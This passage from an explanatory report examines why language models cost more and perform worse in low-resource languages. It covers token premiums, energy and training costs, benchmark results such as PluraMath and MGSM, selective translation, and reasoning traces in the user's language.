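| Largest batch | 512 requests | 128 requests |
| Energy per token | 0.151 joules | 0.312 joules |
| Energy per answer | 95 joules | 2,192 joules |

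The longer answers had 11 times as many tokens but took 23 times as much energy, partly because they ran in smaller batches. Even with 128 requests in both cases, each token took 1.5 times as much energy in the longer answers, because the chip had to read more stored data per token.

Chung and colleagues compared tasks rather than languages, but extra Hindi tokens fill a chip's memory in the same way. The method of calculation can also raise the reported energy per token. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), for example, divides all the energy, including the energy used to process the prompt, by the number of tokens the model generates. A longer prompt therefore raises the energy per token even if the chip runs just as efficiently.

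The same study found that the choice of model can affect energy use more than any of these differences in length. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B wrote almost the same number of tokens, yet their energy use differed by a factor of 23. Researchers therefore can't work out energy use from token counts alone, and *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study across languages, rules out doing so.

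Turning off reasoning is one way to save energy. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, some models without reasoning came within five points of the best score while using a quarter to a sixth of the energy. That saving would offset much of the energy penalty in Hindi. Turning off reasoning might reduce accuracy more in African languages, since the two reasoning models that Lundin and colleagues tested had the smallest gaps between English and those languages.

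### When twice the tokens cost four times as much

Lundin and colleagues also calculate that doubling the tokens quadruples the cost of training a model. By their estimate, Llama 3.1 405B, which cost about $105 million to train, would cost $420 million in a language that needs twice as many tokens and $2.6 billion in one that needs five times as many. Yet in their own figures for running a trained model, doubling the tokens only doubles the cost.

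The fourfold increase comes from attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. When a text has twice as many tokens, the model compares each with twice as many others on average, so it makes four times as many comparisons. But the model also passes each token through its parameters, which takes the same amount of work per token however long the text is.

The size of each part follows from the standard design. A model with *L* layers that represents each token by *d* numbers has about 12*Ld*² parameters. Passing one token through them takes two operations per parameter, or 24*Ld*². In a text of *n* tokens, attention adds an average of about 2*nLd* operations per token. The ratio of attention to the other work is therefore:

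2*nLd* ÷ 24*Ld*² = *n* ÷ 12*d*

Attention becomes the larger part only when a text is longer than 12*d* tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, *d* is 16,384, so the threshold is about 197,000 tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, with a *d* of 4,096, it is about 49,000. The next table shows what happens in a model of the larger size when the same text takes twice as many tokens:

| Length of the English text | Attention as a share of the other work | Increase in computation |
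|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 4% | 2.1 times |
| 131,072 tokens | 67% | 2.8 times |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 533% | 3.7 times |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Because developers cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, doubling the number of tokens doubles the number of sequences and therefore the cost. Even if Meta had also doubled the sequence length, to keep the same content in each sequence, the cost would have risen to about $218 million, roughly half of Lundin and colleagues' estimate.

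They add that languages with high fertility have too little text to incur such training costs. They also cite experiments on European languages in which the choice of tokenizer raised training costs by 68%, far less than a fourfold increase.

Computation growing faster than the number of tokens is a more realistic concern for long documents. On a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, reading the 60,000-token report would take about 7.5 times as much computation as reading the 10,000-token English version. The user would still pay six times as much, because the price per token is fixed. Many newer models reduce the extra computation by limiting most layers to a short span of preceding tokens.

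### Whether tokenization causes the errors

Lundin and colleagues tested 11 models to see whether extra tokens are also associated with wrong answers. They used AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice exam that professionals translated into 16 African languages. It covers elementary mathematics, global facts, geography, microeconomics and international law. On average, the models scored 30 points lower in the African languages than in English.

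OpenAI has not published the tokenizer of o1, one of the 11 models, so the analysis of fertility covers the other ten. For each model and subject, Lundin and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy and fertility across the languages. The line for Llama 3.1 405B in microeconomics is the steepest:

accuracy = 95.3% − 18.5 points × fertility

It predicts 58% for a language with two tokens per word and 40% for one with three.

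Ten models and five subjects give 50 lines, all of which slope downwards. Of these slopes, 24 are statistically significant, meaning that a slope at least as steep would occur less than 5% of the time if fertility and accuracy were unrelated. In 50 tests, two or three would pass that threshold by chance, so Lundin and colleagues applied a stricter standard that allows for the number of tests. Twelve slopes met it, ten of them from four fairly small open-weight models (Phi-4, Pixtral 12B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Aya 23 35B). None came from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1. All the models are from 2024 or early 2025, and the evidence was already weakest for the more capable ones.

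The 50 lines also all use the same languages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A few languages with high fertility and poor results in every subject could make every line slope downwards.

The lines don't show that splitting words into more tokens causes wrong answers, as Lundin and colleagues acknowledge. If a language is rare in the training text, the tokenizer learns few merges for it, which raises fertility, and the model gets less training in the language, which lowers accuracy. High fertility and low accuracy would therefore occur together even if tokenization did no harm. When a model gets a question about inflation wrong in Amharic, the cause might be that the tokenizer splits the words into fragments of characters, or that the training text contained almost nothing about economics in Amharic.

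Two of the models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, share a base model and essentially the same tokenizer, but DeepSeek trained R1 to reason before answering. The average accuracy gap between English and the African languages was 34.4 points for V3 and 22.9 for R1, a third smaller even though the two models split text in essentially the same way. In microeconomics, the drop in accuracy per extra token per word was 15.7 points for V3 and 8.8 for R1, and none of R1's five slopes is significant. But the prompt asked for a single letter with no explanation, so V3 could not work through the questions. Tokenization may also still lower accuracy, with R1's reasoning partly making up for it.

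*DEPART* (2026) included both possible causes in one statistical model. It covered seven open-weight language models, with up to 122 billion parameters, in 63 languages, and accounted for resource class, script and language family along with fertility. It concluded that structural factors explain most of the gaps. Accuracy differed significantly between resource classes. This approach is better than looking at fertility alone, but statistics can't fully separate two causes that nearly always occur together.

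Experiments can separate the possible causes by changing one thing at a time. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review of such research, concludes that performance gaps between languages rarely arise because some languages are harder to model. The gaps shrink when researchers even out how text is split and encoded and how much of each language a model sees, or when they reserve part of the model's capacity for particular languages. This supports the idea that tokenization does some harm, though it is only one of several design choices that contribute to the gaps. The experiments on European languages that Lundin and colleagues cite also found that the choice of tokenizer can affect performance.

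Developers can only train on text that exists, although the review counts the amount of training text as a design choice. A better vocabulary would lower the bill for Amharic speakers, but if the model gets a question about inflation wrong because it was trained on too little Amharic text about economics, someone still has to write or translate that material.

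## The same mathematics problems in Amharic, Chuvash and English

School mathematics problems test reading and reasoning in a language more directly than exams in microeconomics or law do, because they require little outside knowledge. The best-known early test of this kind is MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math). Shi and colleagues created it in 2022 by translating 250 English problems into ten languages, and other researchers later added four more. The developers of Gemini, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have all reported MGSM scores.

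In Song and colleagues' tests on MGSM, Qwen2.5-7B solved 95.2% of the problems in English but 15.2% in Swahili, while Gemma-2-9B solved 89.6% in English and 75.6% in Swahili. Mistranslation can't explain Qwen's low score, because Gemma was given the same Swahili text. Smaller gaps are less trustworthy. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that translation errors and inconsistent scoring skew comparisons between languages, so some of the gaps reported in earlier studies may not have been real. MGSM has also become less useful for comparing strong models because scores have risen so much since 2022.

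PolyMath, a 2025 benchmark, added harder problems. It has four levels, from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads, but nearly all of its 18 languages are well resourced. In July 2026 Hämmerl and colleagues extended it to 18 more languages as PluraMath. Each language has the same 500 problems, 125 per level. In one of the easiest, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model must work out what she earns. Hämmerl and colleagues tested 27 models on the new versions and compared the results with those in English, German, Spanish and Russian.

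### A score dominated by the hardest problems

PluraMath combines the four levels into one difficulty-weighted score, in which each level counts twice as much as the one below it:

score = (low + 2 × medium + 4 × high + 8 × top) ÷ 15

The top level makes up more than half of the score and the low level only a fifteenth. A model that solves every low-level problem and nothing else scores 6.7 out of 100. Two models' results in English show how much this matters:

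| Level | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.6% | 92.8% |
| Medium | 44.8% | 3.2% |
| High | 31.2% | 0% |
| Top | 9.6% | 0% |
| Weighted score | 24.6 | 6.6 |

Qwen3-235B solved more of the low-level problems, but its weighted score is only about a quarter of gpt-oss-120b's.

On average, models scored 2.15 points lower in the new languages than in the four high-resource ones. The gap was 0.67 points for Greek and Polish and 4.86 for Amharic and Chuvash. These gaps look small partly because low-level problems make up only one fifteenth of the weighted score. If two languages differed only on those problems, a gap of 2.15 points would mean that the share solved was 32 percentage points lower, and a gap of 4.86 would mean it was 73 points lower. The true differences at that level are smaller wherever the harder levels also contribute to the gap.

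Languages in higher resource classes generally did better. The correlation between a language's class and its rank in the results is 0.646, where 1 would mean that the two orders match perfectly. With 18 languages, a correlation that strong would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Upper and Lower Sorbian, two Slavic languages of eastern Germany with about 20,000 speakers between them, are clear exceptions. They are in class 1, but their gaps are smaller than that of Amharic, which is in class 2 and has 32 million speakers. This is probably because Sorbian closely resembles Polish and Czech, so models can use what they learned from those languages.

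The choice of model matters more than the choice of language. Here are the weighted scores of GPT-5.4 and of Ministral-3-8B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral:

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 17.3 | 10.7 |
| Chuvash | 14.7 | 1.4 |
| Amharic | 14.2 | 2.7 |
| Odia | 13.4 | 1.5 |

In the three low-resource languages, GPT-5.4 kept 77% to 85% of its English score, while Ministral-3-8B kept 13% to 25%. GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7 across all 18 new languages and 16.2 across the four high-resource ones. Hämmerl and colleagues also describe Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest English score at 33.5, as far steadier than the smaller models.

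However, similar scores across languages don't always mean equal ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 6.3 in the high-resource languages and 6.1 in the others, close to the 6.7 a model gets for solving only the low-level problems. Those make up 25% of the problems, and Gemini answered in the required format only about 26% of the time. It probably finished most of the easy problems in every language and reached its output limit on the rest.

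### Answers cut off at 2,000 tokens

Hämmerl and colleagues limited each answer, including the reasoning trace, to about 2,000 tokens, which helped keep the estimated cost of the experiments below $1,000. Many models need far more tokens than that for a hard problem.

Kang and colleagues used the same English problems from PolyMath's lower three levels but allowed 32,768 tokens. Qwen3-4B then solved 74.7% at the medium level and 53.9% at the high level. Under PluraMath's limit, Qwen3-235B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters, solved 3.2% and 0% respectively. With the longer limit, Qwen3-4B's weighted score in English would be at least 30.8 even if it failed every top-level problem, well above GPT-5.4's 17.3. The two teams checked answers with different software, but that can't account for such a large difference. PluraMath's scores are therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics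 a model can do. They more closely reflect how much it can do in a short answer, which favours models with short reasoning traces, such as GPT-5.4, whose answers averaged fewer than 400 tokens.

The limit also hides differences between languages. A model that solves no high-level problems in English can't do worse on them in Amharic. The high and top levels make up 80% of the weighted score, and most models solved almost none of the top-level problems in any language. The average gap of 2.15 points therefore probably understates the difference for models that had much more to write.

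A token limit could also disadvantage languages with a high token premium. With Qwen3-4B's tokenizer, the average low-level problem takes 60 tokens in English, 141 in Chuvash, 211 in Amharic and 471 in Odia. If a model wrote its reasoning in Odia at the same premium, 2,000 tokens would hold only as much reasoning as 255 tokens of English. A model that reasons in English avoids most of this disadvantage.

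Native speakers read a sample of answers from five models, covering 12 problems per level in Russian and in each of ten new languages. The results don't show a consistent disadvantage for the new languages. DeepSeek-V3.2, which often reasons in the user's language, finished all of its low-level answers in Russian and 88% in the new languages. At the medium level, it finished about a quarter in both. Ministral-3-8B finished only one of 12 medium-level answers in Russian but 55% in the new languages. However, a finished answer doesn't necessarily solve the problem, and Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that models often write less in the new languages because they fail to find a solution.

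The answer format caused further errors, because the contents of the marked box have to match the expected answer exactly. In Ukrainian, gpt-oss-120b correctly calculated that a boat would take five hours to return, but it got no credit because it wrote "5 hours" in the box instead of "5". The native speakers judged that about half of its low-level answers marked wrong were essentially correct, in both Russian and the new languages. For the other four models, the share was at most 4%. Units and punctuation may therefore account for some of gpt-oss-120b's apparent weakness outside English.

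This also casts doubt on one of the study's main conclusions, that strong results go with a general ability to follow instructions. An answer without a box scores zero however good the reasoning is, and a model that runs out of tokens usually hasn't written the box yet. Under these rules, models that follow the format would score better even if mathematical ability and the ability to follow instructions were unrelated.

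Errors in the high-resource versions may have made the gap look slightly smaller. The native speakers corrected the new translations, but the comparison used PolyMath's existing German, Spanish and Russian versions. In one German problem, somebody works "35 weeks per week". A Spanish problem is in Vietnamese, and a Russian one leaves out that the salary should be annual. The native speakers also reported three wrong answers in the English original, but at least one of their corrections is mistaken. For a problem with 60 dogs, twice as many cats, and 12 fewer rabbits than dogs and cats combined, they gave 195 pets instead of PolyMath's correct answer, 60 + 120 + 168 = 348.

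### Misreading a problem or failing to solve it

PluraMath shows where models fail but does little to explain why. Kang and colleagues divide the gap between a model's performance in a given language and in its best language into parts due to understanding, expression and reasoning. To do this, they use their two tests, inserting an English translation and taking the answer from the reasoning trace. Since each change might affect how much the other helps, they measure the effect of each with and without the other and take the average.

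For Qwen3-4B on low-level problems in Swahili, the calculation goes as follows:

- The total gap is 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2 points.
- The translation raises accuracy from 29.3% to 88.0% when the answer comes from the reply, and from 31.7% to 90.1% when it comes from the trace. These are gains of 58.7 and 58.4 points, so understanding accounts for about 58.6.
- Taking the answer from the trace adds 2.4 points without the translation and 2.1 with it, so expression accounts for about 2.2.
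- The remaining 6.4 points count as reasoning.

Harder problems might be expected to shift the balance towards reasoning, but the same calculation gives a similar picture at every level:

| Level | Total gap in Swahili | Understanding | Expression | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67.2 | 58.6 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| Medium | 29.1 | 22.4 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| High | 25.1 | 21.5 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

In German, Qwen3-4B's gap on the low-level problems is only 8.5 points, and understanding accounts for about 1.9 of them. The gap is also smaller in gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model. Across the ten languages, its accuracy on low-level problems averaged 91% of its accuracy in its best language, and 94% with the translation. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 82% and 95%.

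The wording added to the trace doesn't seem to help in itself. In English, where the "translation" only repeats the question, accuracy fell slightly, from 96.5% to 95.2%. But the inserted English is the original problem, so it also corrects any mistakes in the Swahili version. If a translator had left out a number, the model would fail without the English and succeed with it, and the method would wrongly attribute the failure to the model's understanding.

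In another experiment, Kang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate the Swahili questions, mistakes included, into English and gave the translations to Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy was 85.3%, only 2.7 points lower than with the original English. The Swahili text therefore contained nearly all the information needed to solve the problems, and Qwen3-4B was failing to understand it. For Telugu, the difference was 7.2 points, which could come from errors in the Telugu text or in GPT-4.1's translation.

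Song and colleagues strengthened patterns of activity linked to successful reasoning in English. On MGSM in Swahili, this closed 26% of the gap for Gemma-2-9B but only 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had solved 15.2% of the problems. The distinction between reading and reasoning also helps explain this difference, because a model that can't understand the question gains little from better reasoning.

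### Detecting a misread question

If misreading causes most of the errors, a system could translate only the questions that a model has misread. To train and test detectors for this, Kang and colleagues label a question as misread if the model gets it wrong without a translation but right with the correct English one. They label it as understood if the model gets it right without a translation, and leave out questions that it gets wrong either way.

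More than 86% of the remaining questions count as understood, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right most of the time. They therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of misread questions that a detector catches and the share of understood questions that it correctly leaves alone. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 50%. These are the results on low-level problems:

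| Detection method | Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from how often the model misreads each language | 66.2% | 53.4% |
| Asking the model whether it understood | 61.6% | 50.7% |
| Having GPT-4.1-mini read the reasoning trace | 71.7% | 51.9% |
| Average probability the model gave its own tokens | 77.8% | 70.1% |
| Small language model trained on questions and traces | 85.2% | 66.2% |
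| Small network trained on the model's internal state | 85.5% | 75.4% |

Asking the model works less well than guessing from the language alone. The two trained detectors work much better on Qwen3-4B, and they also beat average probability and GPT-4.1-mini in French, Marathi and Wolof, which were not in their training data. The first 4,096 tokens of a trace were about as informative as the whole trace.

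Detection is less reliable for gpt-oss-20b, which misreads fewer questions. On science and engineering questions, the internal-state detector reached 77.3% for Qwen3-4B but only 60.1% for gpt-oss-20b. The detector also needs access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it with a closed model such as GPT-5.4.

### Translating only some of the questions

In selective translation, the model first attempts the question in its original language. If the detector finds signs of misreading, GPT-4.1 translates the question into English and the model tries again with the translation in its trace. The results for Qwen3-4B on low-level problems were:

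| Language | No translation | Selective translation | Everything translated | Share translated selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 1.6% |
| Bengali | 83.2% | 86.7% | 90.4% | 26.1% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 37.9% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| Average of ten languages | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 19.3% |

On average, selective translation achieved five-sixths of the improvement of full translation while translating a fifth of the questions. It did less well on science and engineering questions, where it raised accuracy from 72.7% to 74.3%, while full translation raised it to 76.5%.

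The saving comes mostly from languages in which few questions need translation. In Swahili the system still translated 86% of the questions, each only after the model had generated a reasoning trace that the system then discarded. A low-level problem is about 60 tokens long in English, while a reasoning trace can run to thousands, so translating every Swahili question at the start would probably use fewer tokens and would also give better results. Selective translation makes more sense for a service with users in many languages, or for Telugu and Bengali, where most questions don't need translation.

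Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, removed the separate detector. Their method, LUAR, trains the model to call a translator from within its own reasoning trace. For each training problem, the model makes four attempts in the original language and four with a correct English translation. Translation counts as useful if it raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, for example from one correct answer out of four to three.

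The model first learns from examples of successful answers, some with a call to the translator and some without. It then practises on new problems and receives a reward for each attempt:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a useful translation | 1.1 |
| Correct, without calling the translator | 1.0 |
| Correct, with an unnecessary translation | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0 |

The differences are small so that getting the right answer always matters more than saving a translation.

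Kang and Kim trained the model on questions in Arabic, Thai and Swahili. It also learned to call the translator often in Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in this training, and rarely did so in high-resource languages. By contrast, the older detector, used with Qwen3-8B, requested a translation for 63.5% of the high-level questions that were already in English. It had apparently learned to recognise difficult questions as well as ones the model had misread.

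With Qwen3-4B, LUAR was on average 8.4 points more accurate than standard reinforcement learning. This gap overstates the benefit of learning when to translate, because only LUAR could call a translator, GPT-4.1, which is a much stronger model. A fairer comparison is between LUAR and selective translation, on how well their decisions matched the cases in which translation was useful. On a scale from 0 to 100, LUAR scored 78.3 with Qwen3-4B and selective translation scored 66.9. With Qwen3-8B the difference was much smaller, at 70.5 and 68.5.

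### Why translating back rarely helped in PluraMath

Hämmerl and colleagues also tried translation, but it lowered most models' average scores. They translated the problems back into a high-resource language and gave the models only the result. This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, but the scores for individual languages suggest otherwise:

| Model | Odia, original | Odia, translated back | Turkish, original | Turkish, translated back |
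|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.5 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

In Odia, the three models scored between 0.9 and 9.2 on the original text, but all scored around 4 after translation. The quality of the translation seems to have determined the result. Translation raised the scores of the two models that read Odia badly and lowered the score of DeepSeek, which could already read it. It also lowered all three models' scores in Turkish, which they read well.

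The translator was a version of NLLB-200 with 600 million parameters, far smaller than these three models. Chuvash and the two Sorbian languages are not among the 200 that NLLB-200 covers. The translator also had to leave formulas unchanged, and native speakers found damaged formulas even in the drafts from stronger systems. Kang and colleagues instead used the original English or a translation by GPT-4.1. They also left the original question in the prompt so the model could use it if the translation was unclear.

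The token limit probably contributed too. A perfect English translation won't raise the score of a model that misreads a problem in Amharic if the model needs 10,000 tokens to solve it in English but has to stop at 2,000.

The two studies also differ on whether models that translate well reason well. Kang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.951 between how well a model translates a language into English and how close its accuracy on low-level problems in that language comes to its best accuracy. PluraMath found a correlation of only 0.45 between translation quality and mathematics scores, but its translation scores look unreliable. They use chrF++, which measures overlapping words and strings of letters on a scale from 0 to 100. Good translations between major European languages usually score above 50, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.4 from Dutch into English and 9.4 from Ukrainian. In the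 example Hämmerl and colleagues print, however, its English translation of a Ukrainian sentence is almost identical to the human reference, so the low scores are more likely due to a fault in the scoring than to poor translation.

The evidence therefore favours misreading as the main cause of these errors in small models, at least in languages they handle as poorly as Qwen3-4B handles Swahili. The evidence is weaker for Amharic and Chuvash, which Kang and colleagues did not test. Researchers could settle the question by rerunning PluraMath's problems with the original English in the trace and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

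## Making a model reason in the user's language

Inserting an English translation, as Kang and colleagues did, changes how well a model understands a question. To find out how well it can reason in a language, researchers keep the question the same and change the language of the reasoning trace. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, did this in nine languages. Chinese, French and Japanese have plenty of training text, Afrikaans, Thai and Latvian have less, and Marathi, Telugu and Swahili are low-resource. They compared three conditions:

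- English only: the question and the trace are both in English.
- English trace: the question is in another language, but the model reasons in English.
- Own-language trace: the question and the trace are both in the other language.

The drop from the first condition to the second shows how much a model loses by reading the question in another language, and the drop from the second to the third shows the loss from reasoning in that language.

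Models often don't reason in Telugu when instructed to. Barua and colleagues therefore wrote the first words of each reasoning trace themselves, such as the French for "Okay, I will try to find a solution", and let the model continue. They counted an answer as correct only if at least 90% of the text was in the required language.

### A 7B model in English against a 32B model in Telugu

The main test was 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Barua and colleagues first gave it to DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. In all nine languages, the 32B model did no better when reasoning in the language of the question than the 7B model did working only in English. Switching the reasoning from English to the language of the question lowered the 32B model's accuracy by 28.8 points on average. In Marathi,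 Telugu and Swahili, models of every size scored near zero when they reasoned in the language of the question.

The 7B model also read the questions in English. This advantage hardly matters for Chinese and French, which the models read about as well as English, but in the three low-resource languages part of the difference comes from misreading the questions.

Barua and colleagues also tested a 70B model that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. It solved 56.3% of the problems in English.

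| Language of the question | English trace | Own-language trace |
|---|---|---|
| French | 58.7% | 41.7% |
| Latvian | 47.7% | 21.3% |
| Swahili | 55.3% | 25.3% |
| Telugu | 45.3% | 17.3% |
| Marathi | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| Average of nine languages | 52.6% | 24.2% |

This model read Swahili almost as well as English but lost 30 points when it had to reason in Swahili. Its score of 25.3% is still far above the near-zero scores of the smaller models, which DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so the choice of base model probably matters as well as size. The language rule explains little of the drop in the low-resource languages, where at least 98% of the traces were in the right language. It matters more in Japanese, where the model often switched to Chinese and scored 6.0%.

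### Where own-language traces go wrong

Own-language traces did much better on MMLU-ProX, a multi-subject exam that requires less reasoning per question. In Chinese and French, the 32B model scored higher with own-language traces than with English ones. Barua and colleagues conclude that models can produce a short trace in these languages but have trouble sustaining a long one.

The output limit of 32,768 tokens probably contributed, because the model may have run out of tokens before it could solve the problems in Telugu. On the competition problems, the 32B model's answers to Telugu questions averaged 10,700 tokens with an English trace and 31,100 with a Telugu one. With an average so close to the limit, most of the Telugu answers must have reached or nearly reached it. A Telugu version of the average English answer would exceed the limit if the token premium were above 3.1. Roy and colleagues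 measured a premium of 6.55 for Tamil, a related language, with Qwen2.5-7B's tokenizer.

Some traces also repeated the same sentence endlessly. To see how common such failures were, Barua and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 100 of the 70B model's wrong answers per language and condition by their most serious error. With own-language traces, the share of output failures, mainly repetition and missing answers, rose from 0.7% to 11.3%. The share of faulty reasoning steps fell from 47.6% to 34.4%, and the share of misread questions stayed about the same.

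Conceptual errors, such as using the wrong formula, rose only from 21.4% to 24.9% of wrong answers on average, but in Telugu they doubled from 14% to 28%. The model also got more answers wrong when it reasoned in Telugu, so conceptual errors rose from about 8 in every 100 answers to about 23. Chance may account for some of the doubling, because each sample had only 100 answers and Telugu stands out among comparisons across nine languages and five types of error.

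### Training on 1,000 traces

Few people write down long chains of reasoning in Telugu, so developers have to produce the training material. Barua and colleagues took 1,000 English traces and had Gemini 2.0 Flash translate them into each language. They also had DeepSeek-R1 solve the same problems directly in each language. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on each set and compared the results with a copy trained on 20,000 English traces. In Telugu, the results on the competition problems were:

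| Training | Language of the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 English traces | Telugu | 3.3% |
| 1,000 traces written by DeepSeek-R1 in Telugu | Telugu | 13.7% |
| 1,000 traces translated into Telugu | Telugu | 15.3% |
| 20,000 English traces | English | 34.0% |

Training on a thousand translated reasoning traces closed about two-fifths of the gap between reasoning in Telugu and reasoning in English. When the model reasoned in Telugu, its accuracy on MMLU-ProX rose from 15.5% to 34.0%. In French, which the model already handled well, training on 20,000 English traces worked better than training on the translated ones.

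That comparison used 20 times as many examples in English. When Barua and colleagues used only 1,000 traces in English too, accuracy on 500 mathematics problems averaged 33.4% with own-language traces and 78.3% after training on the translations. The gains were smaller with another base model, Olmo 3 7B, which did slightly worse on MMLU-ProX in Marathi and Telugu after the training.

Further training on mathematics in other languages can make a model reason worse in the user's language. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training Qwen2.5-7B on over a trillion more tokens, mostly mathematical text in English and Chinese. After the same training on English traces, the Math version scored 1 point higher than the original on the 500 problems with English traces, but 20 points lower with traces in the user's language. Part of that drop came from traces that switched to English.

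### Meaning lost on the way into English

*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) also compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's language. It tested open-weight models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Models generally answered more questions correctly when they reasoned in English. The advantage of English was larger for low-resource languages, and much larger on the science questions than on the mathematics problems. On the science questions, reasoning in the question's language lowered accuracy less for Danish than for the five Indian languages.

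Yet reasoning in English can also introduce a mistake. In one Hindi problem, Mike has five pen pals but stops writing to two of them. The other three each send him two five-page letters a week, he replies in kind, and he writes a page in six minutes. The expected answer is three hours (3 people × 2 letters × 5 pages × 6 minutes = 180 minutes). The open-weight model QwQ-32B got this right when it reasoned in Hindi, but in English it took the sentence about letters to mean two in total and answered two hours.

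The Hindi text may be part of the cause. Saji and colleagues produced it with a translation system and then checked it by hand. In the Hindi sentence, the word for "each" comes right before "week", so the sentence can also mean that two letters are sent every week.

Saji and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to estimate how common such mistakes were in the English traces that led to wrong answers. On MGSM, it attributed 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages to a mistranslation or omission, compared with 30% in high-resource ones. On the science questions, the shares ranged from 33% to 44%. Native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam agreed with its classifications in 77% of 150 cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement.

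These figures don't show that a Hindi trace would have avoided the mistakes. GPT-4o-mini only checked whether the English trace had changed or left out information, and a model that misunderstands a sentence in English may misunderstand it in Hindi too. Barua and colleagues found that misreading made up a similar share of errors in both conditions, which supports this possibility. The shares also cover only wrong answers, and there were fewer of those with English traces.

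### The case for a trace the user can read

A user who can't read English can't check an English reasoning trace, even if reasoning in English gives more correct answers. A student in Hyderabad who reads only Telugu would see that an answer was wrong but not which step had failed. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, consider this especially serious in medicine, where someone may need to inspect the reasoning before acting on it. A developer could keep the higher accuracy by translating the English trace for the user, but the translation would use extra tokens and could introduce errors.

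Mofakhami and colleagues also argue that models retrieve some knowledge, particularly about local culture, more easily in the local language. The evidence for this is mixed. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained an 8B model to reason in Japanese. It did worse than the comparison models on tests of Japanese culture, and on coding, mathematics and science it at best matched strong models that reasoned in English. A lack of training text is unlikely to explain these results, since Japanese has far more of it than Telugu or Swahili.

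For the strongest models, the choice may cost little accuracy on easy problems. Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSEA*, had professionals translate MGSM into Southeast Asian languages and told models to reason in the language of the question:

| Model | English | Eight low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0% | 83.6% |
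| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2% | 36.2% |

The eight languages include Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Han and colleagues found that models generally reasoned better in English, but Gemini and Claude would gain only about three points even if English traces closed the whole gap. The difference could be larger on harder problems. Commercial models may also reason in a hidden trace before they write the visible steps, so the instruction may not have controlled all of their reasoning.

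### What accuracy scores miss in Greek

In 2026 several teams trained open-weight models to reason in the user's language by default. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, did this for Greek with models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. They call Greek low-resource, but models in PluraMath did almost as well in Greek as in the high-resource languages, so the Greek results may not carry over to Telugu or Yoruba.

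Before training, none of 1,000 reasoning traces on Greek questions was in Greek. Most mixed English with Greek phrases from the question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then trained the models on about 59,000 Greek examples with traces and a similar number without. Afterwards, 97% to 98% of the traces were in Greek.

Accuracy did not reliably show what had changed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one version three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the examples, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Any difference of less than about eight points between two single training runs could therefore be chance. The 1.6-point difference between translated and directly written Telugu traces could also be chance, although the models and training methods were different.

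The trained Qwen model scored 83.3% on Greek mathematics, compared with 92.9% for the original. Much of the drop came from formatting, because the trained model left out the requested answer line in 24% of its answers across all subjects. Among the mathematics answers that included the line, the trained model scored 95.8% and the original 96.0%. This comparison may overstate the trained model's accuracy if it left out the line more often on questions it was likely to get wrong. Further training with rewards for correct answers reduced the share of missing lines to 2.5% without making the model return to reasoning in English.

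When Kirouane and Petrocheilos used the same questions and changed only the language of the reasoning trace, accuracy in Greek and English differed by 1.4 points, well within the noise. An earlier comparison had shown accuracy 17.5 points lower when reasoning in Greek, but its English questions were easier. Barua and colleagues' 28-point gap came from much harder problems and from models that had not learned to reason in the languages tested.

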